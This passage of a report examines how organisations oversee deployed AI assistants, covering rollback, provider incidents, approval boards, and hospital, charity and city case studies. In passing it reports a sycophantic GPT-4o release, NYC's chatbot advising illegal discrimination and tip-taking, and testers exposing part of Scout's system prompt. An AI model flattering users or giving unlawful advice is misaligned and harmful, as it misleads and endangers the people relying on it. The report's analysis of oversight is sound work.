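Documents are an exception, because restoring last week's index along with everything else may bring back the outdated leave policy that the builders removed on Tuesday. The builders should be able to restore the model and prompt separately and then apply any document corrections made since. A rollback also cannot undo what the assistant has done, such as booking leave or telling 40 people the wrong deadline. Someone has to find those people in the log and write to them.

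In the invented company, the lead builder may reverse any change without asking, and the duty IT manager may do so when the lead builder is away. Only the owner may release a reversed update again. This rule is based on the one for switching the assistant off and has the same purpose. The reviewers cannot reverse a change themselves, but if either of them reports a serious error after a release, the lead builder must reverse the change before investigating.

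The company should practise and time the rollback procedure before each change of model. It should also switch models well before the old one retires. If it switches five days before the retirement date, it has five days in which it can roll back.

### When the provider causes the fault

Providers have more staff and better tests than most deployers, but they still release faulty updates. Their accounts of these incidents are useful because they describe which checks failed.

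Between August and early September 2025, three separate faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). One sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. Another occasionally inserted characters from other scripts into English answers, and a third affected how some servers chose the next word. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the routing fault affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. A user who reached the wrong server was likely to reach it again, so some customers had a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

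A deployer's nightly test might have missed this misrouting. If 16% of requests go to the wrong servers, a run of 40 questions sends about six there, and some of those will still get good answers. The result could look like normal variation between nights. The deployer would be more likely to notice the problem by comparing several nights' results and checking whether complaints had risen in the same week.

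The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is a more troubling case, because the company released it despite a warning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. No test measured flattery, so OpenAI had only these impressions against the release and gave more weight to the favourable figures.

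The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. It began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when the figures look good. It also suspects that the problem came from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial, which is a reason to test the complete release as well as its parts.

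In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said on X that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt and bypassed its review process. It promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and monitor the chatbot around the clock. The change never went through testing, so better tests would not have helped. The invented company should therefore set up its release software to refuse any change without a recorded approval from a second person, and should check whether the contract builder's password can override this rule.

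One of the faults in Anthropic's programming assistant in the spring of 2026 passed several human and automated code reviews, automated tests and use by the company's own staff. Anthropic had changed the software to delete the model's earlier reasoning once when a user resumed a conversation after an hour's break, so that the conversation would resume faster. Because of a bug, the software deleted the reasoning again at every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. The bug appeared only in conversations that had been idle, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

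Two other changes had affected different groups of users at different times, so the three together looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact version customers have. It will also add longer trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might make the assistant less capable. Customers who accessed the model directly were unaffected, because all three faults were in the products built around it. A deployer that notices worse answers should find out whether the provider changed the model or the product, because each needs a different test.

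### Approval boards or peer review

DORA's *Accelerate* (2019), a report based on a survey of software workers, found no evidence that requiring an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes led to fewer failed changes. Respondents who needed such approval were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. The report therefore offers little support for a manager who wants a committee to approve every future change after an incident like these.

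DORA suggests that approval boards can add risk. When approval is slow, teams save up changes and release them together, and a large release is more likely to fail and harder to diagnose. DORA recommends that a colleague review each change and automated tests check it, with more scrutiny for riskier changes. It would reserve the board for coordinating teams and for decisions such as whether to accept more risk to meet a deadline. A clear process also helps, as respondents who understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group.

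The comparison with boards has weaknesses. It comes from a survey, and some organisations may have set up boards because their earlier releases failed. DORA also counts release speed as part of performance, so a board that slows releases will lower an organisation's rating almost by definition. The finding about failed changes is more relevant to a leave assistant, but it is only a lack of evidence that boards help.

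DORA's later work supports testing more strongly than it supports the case against approval boards. Google Cloud (2025) reports that AI tools let teams produce changes faster, but that more changes lead to instability where automated testing, version control and feedback are weak. A company whose builders use AI to rewrite prompts and retrieval code could easily have this problem if, for example, it makes ten changes a week and nobody has updated the test set since launch.

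This research applies only partly to language-model assistants. An assistant's answers vary when the same test is repeated, while a payroll program gives the same result each time. Another programmer can usually tell whether payroll code is right, but a second builder who reviews a prompt about leave may know no more about leave than the first. Peer review of an assistant therefore has to include someone who knows the subject. The GPT-4o case suggests that this person also needs the authority to hold a release when the figures look good but the answers do not.

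A board might not have stopped that release, because its members would have seen the same favourable figures. In the invented company, a board would mainly cause delay. The reviewers' monthly sample suggests that outdated policies cause about 300 conversations a month to go wrong. The company's committee meets once a quarter, so a correction would wait more than six weeks on average, and over 400 more conversations would go wrong in that time. Peer review, a full test and a quick rollback are a better choice than board approval for nearly every change to the policy assistant.

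Replacing the model in the tool that ranks job applicants could change who gets an interview, and rejected applicants have no practical way to notice a fault and report it. A substantial modification could also bring the company new legal duties. The head of recruitment should therefore ask someone outside the team to decide whether to make such a change, even if the decision takes a month. Corrections to the tool's help text can go through the ordinary process.

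## How organisations have run assistants in daily use

Two US hospital systems, a British advice charity and New York City have each put an assistant into daily use, and the results are publicly documented. Duke Health and Stanford Medicine reviewed some of the output and fixed faults as they found them. The charity had a supervisor check every answer. New York kept its assistant running after journalists showed that it was telling business owners to break the law.

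### Scout at Duke Health

Scout answers a clinician's question about one patient by searching that patient's notes, test results and medications. Each claim in the answer links to its source, so the clinician can check it. Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, an in-house team, built and runs it. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes 11 months in which 2,635 people gave Scout 80,465 tasks.

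Duke began with a randomised trial in autumn 2025. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues gave 20 staff ten realistic cases each, half to complete with Scout and half with the patient record system alone. Scout cut the average time per case by 37.6%, from 9.67 minutes to 6.03. Senior doctors who did not know which method had been used rated accuracy and relevance about the same, and completeness 0.84 points higher with Scout on a scale from 0 to 10. However, only one doctor marked each set of cases, and that doctor had also written them. The trial also did not test how Duke governs the tool.

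During the trial, Duke gave 213 staff who had previously worked with the institute the chance to try Scout on real work. More specialties joined in 2026, and staff told colleagues about it. From January to April, Duke's information security office examined whether Scout could leak data or be misused. Testers could not get it to reveal one patient's data in another patient's record, but they could expose more of the system prompt than intended by substituting characters. One access group had also grown past 500 people, too many for the existing access review method.

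The office also required an audit log that could be independently verified. The institute now sends its records of prompts and responses to Duke's store for logs containing health information. If someone complains about Scout, an investigator should not have to rely solely on records kept by the team that built it.

The security office approved Scout on 3 April, and the compliance office and the committee that oversees clinical algorithms confirmed their approval on 27 April. On 9 July, Duke made Scout available to 8,306 accounts belonging to doctors and certain other clinicians. This release did not include registered nurses, though some already had access through the earlier stages. Clinicians in the new group had to complete an 11-minute course before using Scout, and about a third of those eligible completed it within four weeks.

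Each entry in Scout's log links a user, a patient record, a response and its citations. All users must acknowledge a notice saying that Duke logs their use for safety monitoring, quality improvement and product development, and that it may contact them about surveys. "Product development" is broad, and a works council would probably ask what it includes and whether managers can see what each user asked.

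The log also has gaps. A separate export of user records contains 101 fewer people than the task log, and nearly all the missing people date from before the July launch. Yeh and colleagues note that Duke recorded access least systematically in the earliest stages. People may later want to know who used the assistant during a pilot, even if the pilot seemed too small and informal to need good records.

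Users rated only 4.2% of the 6,641 tasks in the first three months, so the institute also tried an automated grader. In five outputs from the trial, the grader flagged 17 of 187 claims as unsupported. People checked every claim by hand and found that 11 of the flags were wrong. Two more flagged claims were true but lacked a proper citation. The remaining errors included outdated information and symptoms listed in the wrong category. The grader had correctly passed the other 170 claims, but five outputs are too few to show that it rarely misses an error. Gao and colleagues therefore have clinicians review each new use of Scout and add the cases to a reference set. The grader helps check for regressions when the model or prompt changes.

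In April 2026, clinicians testing a task that drafts discharge summaries found one of the two faults that Duke describes in detail. Scout sometimes misread doses written out in prose and added them up incorrectly. The totals looked plausible, so only someone familiar with clinical notes would have spotted the mistake. The institute changed the task to copy medication details word for word and never calculate a dose. By June, it had added the same rule to Scout's system prompt so that it applied to all users. No faulty summary had entered a patient's record.

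The institute found the other fault in its own tests in May. If part of a search failed after the software had checked for supporting evidence, Scout could answer without any. The builders moved the check to just before the final answer and added two regression tests, which they run before every release. They also built an error-reporting form into Scout that alerts the technical team, because informal channels had become too slow as use grew. Hundreds of people had been using Scout for months by then. The security review was not designed to find either fault because it covered leaks and misuse, not clinical accuracy.

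Scout's users can save a prompt as a "SmartTask" and reuse it with other patients. The more people a SmartTask serves, the more evidence Duke requires:

| Users | Evidence required | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user checks every output | The user |
| About 1–5, as a trial | Over 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance, with at least five patient cases | Local team |
| About 6–20 | At least 30 evaluated runs, including a safety check, and training material | Local team, with central review |
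| Everyone with that need | Continuing automated checks, with major findings reported to governance | Health system |

By August, users had saved 752 SmartTasks and run them 15,322 times, but only two were approved for use across the health system. The five-case test is weak. A task tested on exactly five cases must succeed in all of them to exceed 85%, but one that fails a fifth of the time would still do so about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds. The approval levels still let clinicians experiment without treating every private prompt as an official tool. Each SmartTask also has an identifier, so Duke can find the people who used a faulty one.

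The team made another change because senior leaders wanted lower running costs. Scout originally offered a one-click search of a patient's full history, at a median cost of $1.51 per task, compared with $0.13 for a search of the last 30 days. Between May and July, the team replaced the full-history option with a two-year one, though clinicians can still search the full history by entering the dates themselves. The median cost of a task fell from $1.35 in February to $0.27 in early August and $0.09 in the month to 23 September. The shorter searches contributed to this fall, but they can't be the only cause, because the cost kept falling after the full-history option had gone.

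A clinician who accepts the two-year default could miss a diagnosis more than two years old, and users tend to keep default settings, as they did in Anthropic's programming assistant. Duke has not published a comparison of answers before and after the change. A deployer that shortens a search to save money should therefore rerun its reference set, including questions whose answers lie outside the new limit.

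About 46% of users who had started early enough to measure were active in their sixth month. Many clinicians therefore kept finding a use for Scout, but the figure does not measure how often its answers were wrong. The study did not reassess the quality of Scout's work after the trial and has no complete list of incidents. It followed the wider launch for only 29 days and did not establish any effect on patient safety or quality of care.

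### ChatEHR at Stanford Medicine

At Stanford, clinicians use ChatEHR to ask questions about a patient from inside the record system. It also has seven "automations" that run fixed prompts over groups of patients, for example to find those who may need hospice care. A data science team in the IT department built and runs ChatEHR. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that being in that department gives the team direct access to the people who handle network security and connections to other systems.

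The paper credits 110 contributors in addition to its authors, from areas including training, security and patient safety. It doesn't convert this number into full-time jobs, so another hospital cannot use it to estimate staffing. The ChatEHR pilot began with 15 users in January 2025 and grew to about 150. Stanford's executives reviewed the results that August and approved a wider launch. In September, ChatEHR opened to about 7,000 clinicians, who were asked to watch a training video first.

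The team monitors whether the system runs properly, whether its output is correct and whether it leads to anything useful. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) sets out this approach, which is built around a duty to act when a system goes wrong. For the hospice automation, software records errors and delays, and clinicians say whether they agree with each suggested patient. They agreed in 81% of cases. The team also tracks the share of confirmed patients who are later referred to hospice, which is 20%. Some other automations have no figures for correctness because they started before the team collected feedback consistently.

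Free-form questions are harder to check because they have no agreed answers. The team sorts them by task and examines a 10% sample of conversations. The autumn 2025 sample included 719 summaries of patient records. Each contained an average of 0.73 unsupported statements and 1.60 that contradicted the record. Half the summaries had no more than one such error. Human reviewers found that most of ChatEHR's errors in the pilot involved the order of events, test values, who had done what, or the purpose of a patient's care.

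An automated grader, not clinicians, produced these rates. It compares each piece of a summary with up to 200 passages retrieved from the record, so it may count a true statement as an error if the search misses the right passage. Duke used a similar grader, checked 17 of its flags by hand, and found that most were wrong. If the same proportion of Stanford's flags were wrong, the true rate would be below one error per summary, not 2.33. This estimate is rough because Duke's sample was small and the two hospitals used different models as graders. Stanford still needs to check a sample by hand before it can treat 2.33 as the error rate.

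User ratings are an incomplete measure of an assistant's quality. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant, almost certainly ChatEHR, in a medical centre's patient records. Users rated 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%. In cardiology, physicians rejected nine of the ten answers they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected one of 40. The physicians who gave reasons complained of false information or missing detail, while the nurse practitioners may have needed only an overview. Residents (doctors in training) used the assistant often but seldom rated it. The average rating could change when different people start using the assistant, even if its answers stay the same.

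Unell and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether a user would reject an answer, based on the question and who asked it. At its most cautious setting, the model flagged 25 questions, and users rejected the answers to 22 of them. It missed 146 other rejections. A team could use such a model to choose conversations for a targeted sample, but because it predicts dissatisfaction, it would miss wrong answers that users believe.

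ChatEHR's core team chooses which requested changes to make by their likely clinical benefit and practicality. During the pilot, for example, it responded to feedback by letting users choose the period and types of record to search. Whenever a provider updates or retires the model, the team reruns each affected automation's reference set and uses the results to decide whether to switch. In early tests, the team found that two-thirds of the summaries written before appointments in one clinic were usable, but nurses could use only an eighth of the draft summaries of their shifts. Shift summaries are not among the seven automations now in use.

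By July 2026, ChatEHR had more than 3,400 active users and had handled over 150,000 sessions, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*. Stanford estimates that the whole system saved $6 million in its first year. The chat tool's potential savings, about $2.2 million, depend on the assumption that each question saves a physician ten minutes. Scout saved about 3.6 minutes per case in its trial, and using that figure in Stanford's calculation would give about $800,000 a year. Scout's cases were different, so this is not a better estimate for ChatEHR, but it shows how much the result depends on the assumed time saved.

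Nobody knows how often ChatEHR's errors affect care. When Shah and colleagues wrote their paper, the team was still planning to link each fact to its place in the record, so checking an answer took more work than it did with Scout. They warn that clinicians may check answers less often as they get used to the tool, and suggest tracking how often clinicians open the source documents.

### Caddy at Citizens Advice

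Citizens Advice is a network of British charities that gives free help with matters such as benefits, debt and housing. Less experienced advisers often need a supervisor's help, and an account from Stanford Law School describes how delayed replies kept clients waiting. Citizens Advice in Greater Manchester built an assistant called Caddy to speed up answers and reduce the demands on supervisors, according to *Building Caddy* (2025) by SCVO, Scotland's membership body for charities. i.AI, a UK government team that develops AI tools, later supported its wider use.

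When a charity adviser types a client's question into the office chat system, the assistant, Caddy, searches a few trusted sources, such as the government's website and the charity's own guidance, and drafts an answer with references. *Introducing Caddy* explains that a supervisor must review the draft before the adviser can see it. If the charity keeps the supervisors' decisions, it has an expert's verdict on every answer without having to draw a sample.

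Supervisors can stop or correct a bad answer from Caddy, but this doesn't fix its cause. If an outdated page about housing benefit keeps causing the same mistake, a supervisor has to catch it every time until someone updates or removes the page. Supervisors therefore need a quick way to report the fault to whoever maintains the sources.

In early trials of the AI assistant Caddy, covering more than 1,000 calls, supervisors could pass on 80% of its answers unchanged, usually within four minutes. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* adds that advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as a control group to say they felt confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem. Newsio's *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (2025) reports that the average call length fell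 from eight minutes to four.

These figures suggest that Caddy saves time, but they do not show how many wrong answers supervisors approved. Supervisors who find four out of five drafts acceptable may start to skim them, and advisers can be confident in answers that are wrong. The charity could have a second supervisor check a random sample of approved answers without seeing the first decision. In March 2025, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he was determined to spread the technology through government, but it is unclear how widely advisers use Caddy now.

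### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. The Department of Small Business Services worked on it with a contractor, Nuvalence, using Microsoft's cloud platform. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation ran the larger MyCity project, which aimed to put city services in one place online. At least two public bodies and two companies were therefore involved in the chatbot.

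The review that became public came from journalists at The Markup and THE CITY, who questioned New York City's chatbot in 2024 and published its mistakes. VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC's Troubled Chatbot* recounts that it told landlords how to discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers and employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips. Both are illegal in New York. The business owners who asked such questions would have struggled to catch these errors.

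The officials involved knew a chatbot could do this kind of damage. In a recorded discussion, the department's commissioner, Kevin Kim, mentioned the Air Canada chatbot that had misinformed a customer about refunds and led to a lawsuit. "That can't happen to government," Kim said, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). In the same discussion, a co-founder of Nuvalence said the question in every conversation with Kim's team had been "How do we get to yes?" The co-founder described concerns as something to work through, "but not as a means to slow things down".

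After the journalists published their findings, the city strengthened its warning that the answers were not legal advice, but left the chatbot on its official website. NYU Tandon's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* quotes Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, calling this "reckless and irresponsible". Mayor Eric Adams argued that improvements would make it the best chatbot, according to TechRadar's *Zohran Mamdani is set to kill off New York's functionally unusable business*. The city could have tried to block questions about tips and housing vouchers while it worked on those improvements, rather than relying on a warning that left business owners to find the errors themselves.

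The chatbot was still running when Zohran Mamdani became mayor on 1 January 2026. Later that month, almost 22 months after the first reports, he announced that he would end it. He called it "functionally unusable". City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) describes how he used its cost of about $500,000 as an example of waste in a city with a $12 billion budget gap. The city had not yet set a date for taking it down when The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026) appeared.

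A city audit completed in December 2025 found that the wider MyCity project was "poorly managed" and had cost $100 million so far. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* criticises both project management and contract oversight. That finding fits the chatbot's history but concerns the whole project, and it doesn't explain why the chatbot stayed online. The public record also doesn't show how often the chatbot was wrong or how many business owners acted on its advice. The cost of maintaining it was still unclear when Mamdani announced its end.

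### Comparing the four

| Assistant | Who ran it | Who checked answers | Who could change or stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | In-house innovation institute | The clinician asking, plus experts for new shared uses | The institute, with separate approval for wider access |
| ChatEHR | Data science team in the IT department | The clinician asking, plus an automated check of a sample | The core team, with executives approving the wider launch |
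| Caddy | Local charity, later with government support | A supervisor, before the adviser saw the answer | Supervisors for single answers, builders for the tool |
| MyCity | City agencies and contractors | Journalists, after launch | City government |

Duke and Stanford each gave their assistant to a permanent in-house team that could change it. Clinicians at Duke who noticed the dose errors could report them to people able to rewrite the task and then the system prompt. New York relied on outside contractors for much of MyCity, which may have slowed corrections. Mamdani's decision showed that the city could stop the chatbot, but it apparently had no rule requiring it to take the chatbot, or at least the topic, out of service after a certain kind of error.

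Caddy has the strictest review, but copying it would take a lot of staff time. If reviewers at the invented company spent two minutes on each of its 30,000 monthly conversations before staff saw the answers, the work would take 1,000 hours a month, or more than six full-time employees. Staff would also have to wait for a reviewer to be free. For the 600 conversations about parental leave, the same check would take only 20 hours a month. That might be worth doing while the assistant gives wrong answers on the topic, though sending those questions straight to a personnel officer might take no longer.

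Scout and ChatEHR rely more on their users to check answers, because those users can open the patient's record and are trained to judge what the tool tells them. An employee asking about leave, like a New York business owner, is less able to do this. The invented company should therefore be cautious about copying the hospitals' approach, even though their systems are the best documented of the four.

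The people who ran or promoted Scout, ChatEHR and Caddy supplied nearly all the evidence about them. Staff at the institute that built Scout wrote the main paper on its use, Shah and colleagues present Stanford as a "national exemplar", and i.AI announced Caddy's trial figures. These teams report some failures, including the unusable shift summaries and the dose errors, which makes their accounts more credible. But they chose what to measure and publish, and organisations that abandon an assistant have little reason to write about it.

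The evidence on New York's chatbot comes mainly from journalists, an auditor and the mayor who replaced Adams. The journalists could prove that it gave illegal advice by testing it from outside, but they could not tell how often it did so because they could not draw a random sample from its log. To compare the four assistants fairly, someone independent would need to read a random sample of each one's conversations and judge the answers by the same standard.

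## Evidence on which arrangements work

The accounts of Scout, ChatEHR, Caddy and MyCity each describe a single arrangement, so they cannot show whether a different one would have done better. Finding out requires measuring the same things in at least two arrangements. One arrangement works better than another if it leads to fewer harmful errors, faster repairs or longer useful service, and the comparison should also record the money and staff hours each one takes.

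Error counts are hard to compare across arrangements because the arrangement affects how many errors are found. If the invented company doubled its reviewers' hours, they would report about twice as many wrong answers, even if the assistant had not changed. If the company stopped reviewing logs, the reported errors would almost disappear. This is another reason to have outsiders count the errors in random samples of equal size under each arrangement.

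### Ranking the study designs

Suppose a company wants to know whether to review logs weekly or monthly. The table ranks the studies that could answer this question from strongest to weakest.

| Design | What happens | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which departments get weekly review | Too few departments, or fixes that spread between them |
| Before-and-after study with a comparison group | Some departments switch to weekly review and others do not | Departments that switch may already be better run |
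| Simple before-and-after study | Every department switches in June | Anything else that changes around June |
| Comparison between organisations | Researchers measure errors at companies with weekly and monthly review | Differences in size, budget and skill |
| Survey | Managers report how they review logs and how well their AI is doing | The same differences, plus mistaken or flattering answers |
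| Case report | One company describes its own experience | Nothing to compare it with, and failures often go unpublished |

This order is only a guide, since a trial with four departments may be less informative than a careful before-and-after study of 40. Simple before-and-after studies are especially weak for language-model assistants because providers often replace their models. If the error rate fell from 3% to 2% after a switch to weekly review in June, but the company also got a new model in July, the company could not tell which change had helped. The study of usage targets at a Chinese medical-device company avoided this problem by comparing branches that lowered their targets at different times.

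*Clinical AI Beyond Development* draws similar distinctions for hospital AI. A study of live monitoring can show that monitoring detects problems, but not that one method leads to better outcomes than another. A simulation can suggest why monitoring might fail, but cannot show that a remedy works in practice.

### Evidence on monitoring tools

Of the 94 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool and 16 report practitioners' experiences. The table shows how the 78 support their claims. In the table, "Other sources" are mainly product websites, blogs and preprints.

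| Evaluation | Academic sources | Other sources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Offline or in controlled conditions | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| In live use | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 24 | 54 | 78 |

Evidence on generative AI comes mostly from vendors' claims. The tool maker Sentry reports that more than 600 engineers at Anthropic use its product, that productivity rose by 10–15% and that teams resolved incidents 20–30% faster. Deployers should look for results like faster repair, but the review classes these figures as claims without a formal evaluation. Other vendors cite only usage, such as 4,000 teams or 10 billion monitored outputs.

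Even the formal evaluations mostly measure how accurately and quickly a tool detects faults, and few examine whether it helps staff or improves business results. A tool could flag every answer that relies on last year's leave policy and still not help employees if nobody removes the policy. Fixing detected faults seems to be a common difficulty, since 31 sources report trouble tracing a fault to its cause and 30 report organisational problems such as unclear responsibilities or missing skills.

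The figure of 45 unevaluated tools partly reflects how Naveed and colleagues chose their sources. They included product websites, which rarely describe experiments, and excluded approaches tested only on benchmarks with no evidence of real use. Some vendors may also have unpublished results. A deployer buying a monitoring tool should therefore ask what the vendor measured, what it compared the result with and who did the counting.

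### Evidence from hospital AI

Hospitals have studied AI in daily use for longer than most employers, but they have little direct evidence on how best to monitor it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review published in July 2026, included 18 studies from the 1,214 records it found. Only some of these studies followed AI in live use, mostly in radiology and in rich countries. None was a prospective trial that changed how a hospital monitored or governed its AI and measured the effect. The review treats its studies of large language models as evidence about safety before deployment, not about monitoring afterwards.

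In one of the 18 studies, consultants gave a second reading, and the team tracked patients who came back, investigated the causes of missed cases and compared software versions. This shows that a hospital can do such work and find errors by doing it. But the study had no comparison group, so it does not show how many errors the same staff would have caught with a simpler method.

Another study in the review shows how successful use can make a model look worse. Suppose a model warns that a patient is getting worse, doctors act, and the patient recovers. If the hospital checks only the outcome, it will count a useful warning as a false alarm. Something similar could happen at the invented company if the assistant warns an employee about a deadline, the employee meets it, and a reviewer later marks the warning as unnecessary.

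*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 earlier reviews, which widely recommended monitoring after deployment but offered few examples of mature systems in routine care. In a 2024 review by Andersen and colleagues, only nine of 39 sources described monitoring methods that anyone had tested or used in clinical practice. Three covered fairness, and one of those described a method in use. In another review, 84% of the frameworks for introducing clinical AI covered planning, but only 24% covered improvement after deployment.

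The same paper cites a review of 75 silent trials, which are shadow tests on current patients. The tools often performed worse in these trials than in earlier tests on old records. This is good support for the invented company's shadow tests, but it is little help in deciding who should review the logs afterwards.

The two 2026 reviews share a lead author, databases and a search date of 28 February 2026, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The July review also left out preprints and hospitals' unpublished reports, where much of the newest work on language models appears. Better evidence may therefore exist that neither review found.

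### Company surveys

Surveys cover many more organisations, and several link oversight to better results. The most direct is *Regular AI System Assessments Triple the Likelihood of High GenAI Value* (2025). In May and June 2025, the research and advisory company Gartner surveyed 360 people at organisations with at least 250 employees. Organisations that regularly audited and assessed their AI systems were over three times more likely to achieve high value from generative AI.

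The accounting and consulting firm EY surveyed 975 senior executives at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue (*Companies advancing responsible AI governance linked to better business outcomes*, 2025). Companies with real-time monitoring were 34% more likely to report improved revenue growth and 65% more likely to report improved cost savings. "34% more likely" could mean, for example, that 60% of companies with monitoring reported an improvement, compared with 45% of those without.

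The 34% figure does not mean that revenue grew 34% faster, though it is easy to misread that way. EY (2025) writes that British respondents with an oversight committee "reported 35% more revenue growth". If this figure was calculated in the same way as the global ones, it describes how many people reported an improvement, not how large the improvement was.

McKinsey's *The state of AI*, based on 1,491 survey responses from July 2024, found that chief executive oversight of AI governance was among the factors most closely associated with a reported effect on profit. Of the 25 factors tested, redesigning work processes had the strongest association. Among 12 practices for introducing generative AI, tracking well-defined performance indicators had the strongest association. However, more than 80% of respondents saw no tangible effect on their organisation's overall profit, so these associations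 depend on a minority of respondents.

IBM (2025) surveyed more than 600 chief AI officers and reported a 10% higher return on AI spending at organisations with such an officer. The reported advantage was 36% where the officers ran a central team, or a central team with branches in departments. This seems to favour central or mixed teams over purely departmental ones, but the officers had an obvious reason to rate the results of their own work highly.

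*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) presents McKinsey's latest survey of 1,719 respondents, conducted in May and June. It compares 92 "high performers", who attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and call its value significant, with 1,429 others. The high performers were twice as likely to say that senior leaders were committed to AI and that their organisation had a defined process for measuring its effects. The published comparison does not cover oversight committees or regular assessments, so it cannot confirm Gartner's main finding.

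In a Gartner survey reported in *45% of Organizations With High AI Maturity Keep AI Projects Operational* (2025), 45% of leaders at organisations with high AI maturity said their projects stayed in use for at least three years, compared with 20% at organisations with low maturity. The 432 respondents answered in late 2024, about two years after ChatGPT's release, so any project that had already lasted three years must have predated the current kind of assistant.

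### How size and skill can mislead

Large or well-run organisations are more likely both to assess their AI regularly and to get good results from it. This could produce a strong correlation between assessment and results even if assessment had no effect. In the invented figures below, half of large firms and 5% of small ones get high value from AI, whether or not they assess it.

| Firms | Number | With high value |
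|---|---|---|
| Large, with assessments | 400 | 200 (50%) |
| Large, without assessments | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Small, with assessments | 100 | 5 (5%) |
| Small, without assessments | 400 | 20 (5%) |
| All with assessments | 500 | 205 (41%) |
| All without assessments | 500 | 70 (14%) |

Firms with assessments appear almost three times as likely to get high value, close to the difference Gartner found. But a small firm that introduced assessments would gain nothing. Gartner does not mention any adjustment for size in its announcement.

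AI governance and adoption both vary with company size. In McKinsey's 2024 data, large organisations followed more of the recommended practices and were over twice as likely as small ones to have a dedicated team for introducing generative AI. In 2026, 54% of respondents at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue said they were expanding AI across the business, compared with a third at smaller companies. Size cannot fully explain the link between a chief executive's oversight and profit, because that link was especially strong among large companies. Competent management could still explain both the oversight and the profit, but it is much harder to measure than revenue.

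Good results may sometimes lead to a practice, rather than follow from it. Gartner found that organisations able to extend generative AI beyond low-risk uses and trusted users were 3.3 times more likely to report high value, but companies naturally extend a tool that is already doing well. A company with a successful assistant may also find it easier to fund regular audits.

The way people answer can also create a link between measuring AI's effects and high performance. A respondent can hardly say that AI produced 5% of profit unless someone has tried to measure it. McKinsey's high performers would therefore be more likely to have a measurement process even if measurement did not improve results.

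Executives may also be poor judges of their own controls. EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* reports that only 12% of the 975 executives correctly matched controls to all five risks they were shown. Chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%. EY used these same executives' answers to decide which companies to count as having real-time monitoring.

The advantage IBM reported for organisations with a chief AI officer halved in a year. *The rise and ROI of the chief AI officer* puts it at 5% in 2026, when 76% of surveyed organisations had the role, up from 26% in 2025. If the first organisations to appoint one were already good at using AI, the gap would shrink as others copied them. But the two surveys may have reached different kinds of organisations, so the fall does not prove this explanation.

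Copying a list of practices from such surveys would be risky for a company. McKinsey's 2026 list includes making employees' use of AI a factor in managing their performance, but a usage target at the Chinese medical-device company led to thousands of pointless queries. The companies behind all these surveys also sell advice or software for managing AI. The results can help a company choose what to test, as can DORA's survey finding on approval boards. The US hospital survey adds little here because it covered who was accountable for AI but not which arrangement gave better results.

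### Pruning alerts in older hospital software

Hospitals also maintain older, rule-based software that alerts clinicians when, for example, two prescribed drugs may interact. To keep clinicians from ignoring the alerts, some hospitals regularly review the rules and remove or rewrite the least useful ones. This work resembles maintaining an AI assistant but is easier to measure, because the software records every alert.

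In 2022, McCoy and colleagues described Clickbusters, a programme at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in which clinicians reviewed alerts using a ten-step process. The hospital had 419 alerts, which appeared about 488,000 times a week, though fewer than a tenth of those appearances interrupted the clinician's work. Participants reviewed 84 of the alerts in two three-month rounds. The weekly total fell by more than 70,000, or about 15%.

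A simple before-and-after comparison is fairly convincing evidence for this result, since removing or narrowing a rule directly reduces how often its alert appears. It is much weaker evidence that patients became safer, because a hospital can cut alerts by 15% by removing either useless warnings or ones that would have prevented harm.

The invented company could still follow the programme's example by listing its policy documents, dividing them among people who know the subject and giving them three months to check each one. It should then measure wrong answers as well as the number of documents removed. It should also expect less predictable effects than Vanderbilt had, because a language model may use the remaining documents in a new way.

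### A feasible trial

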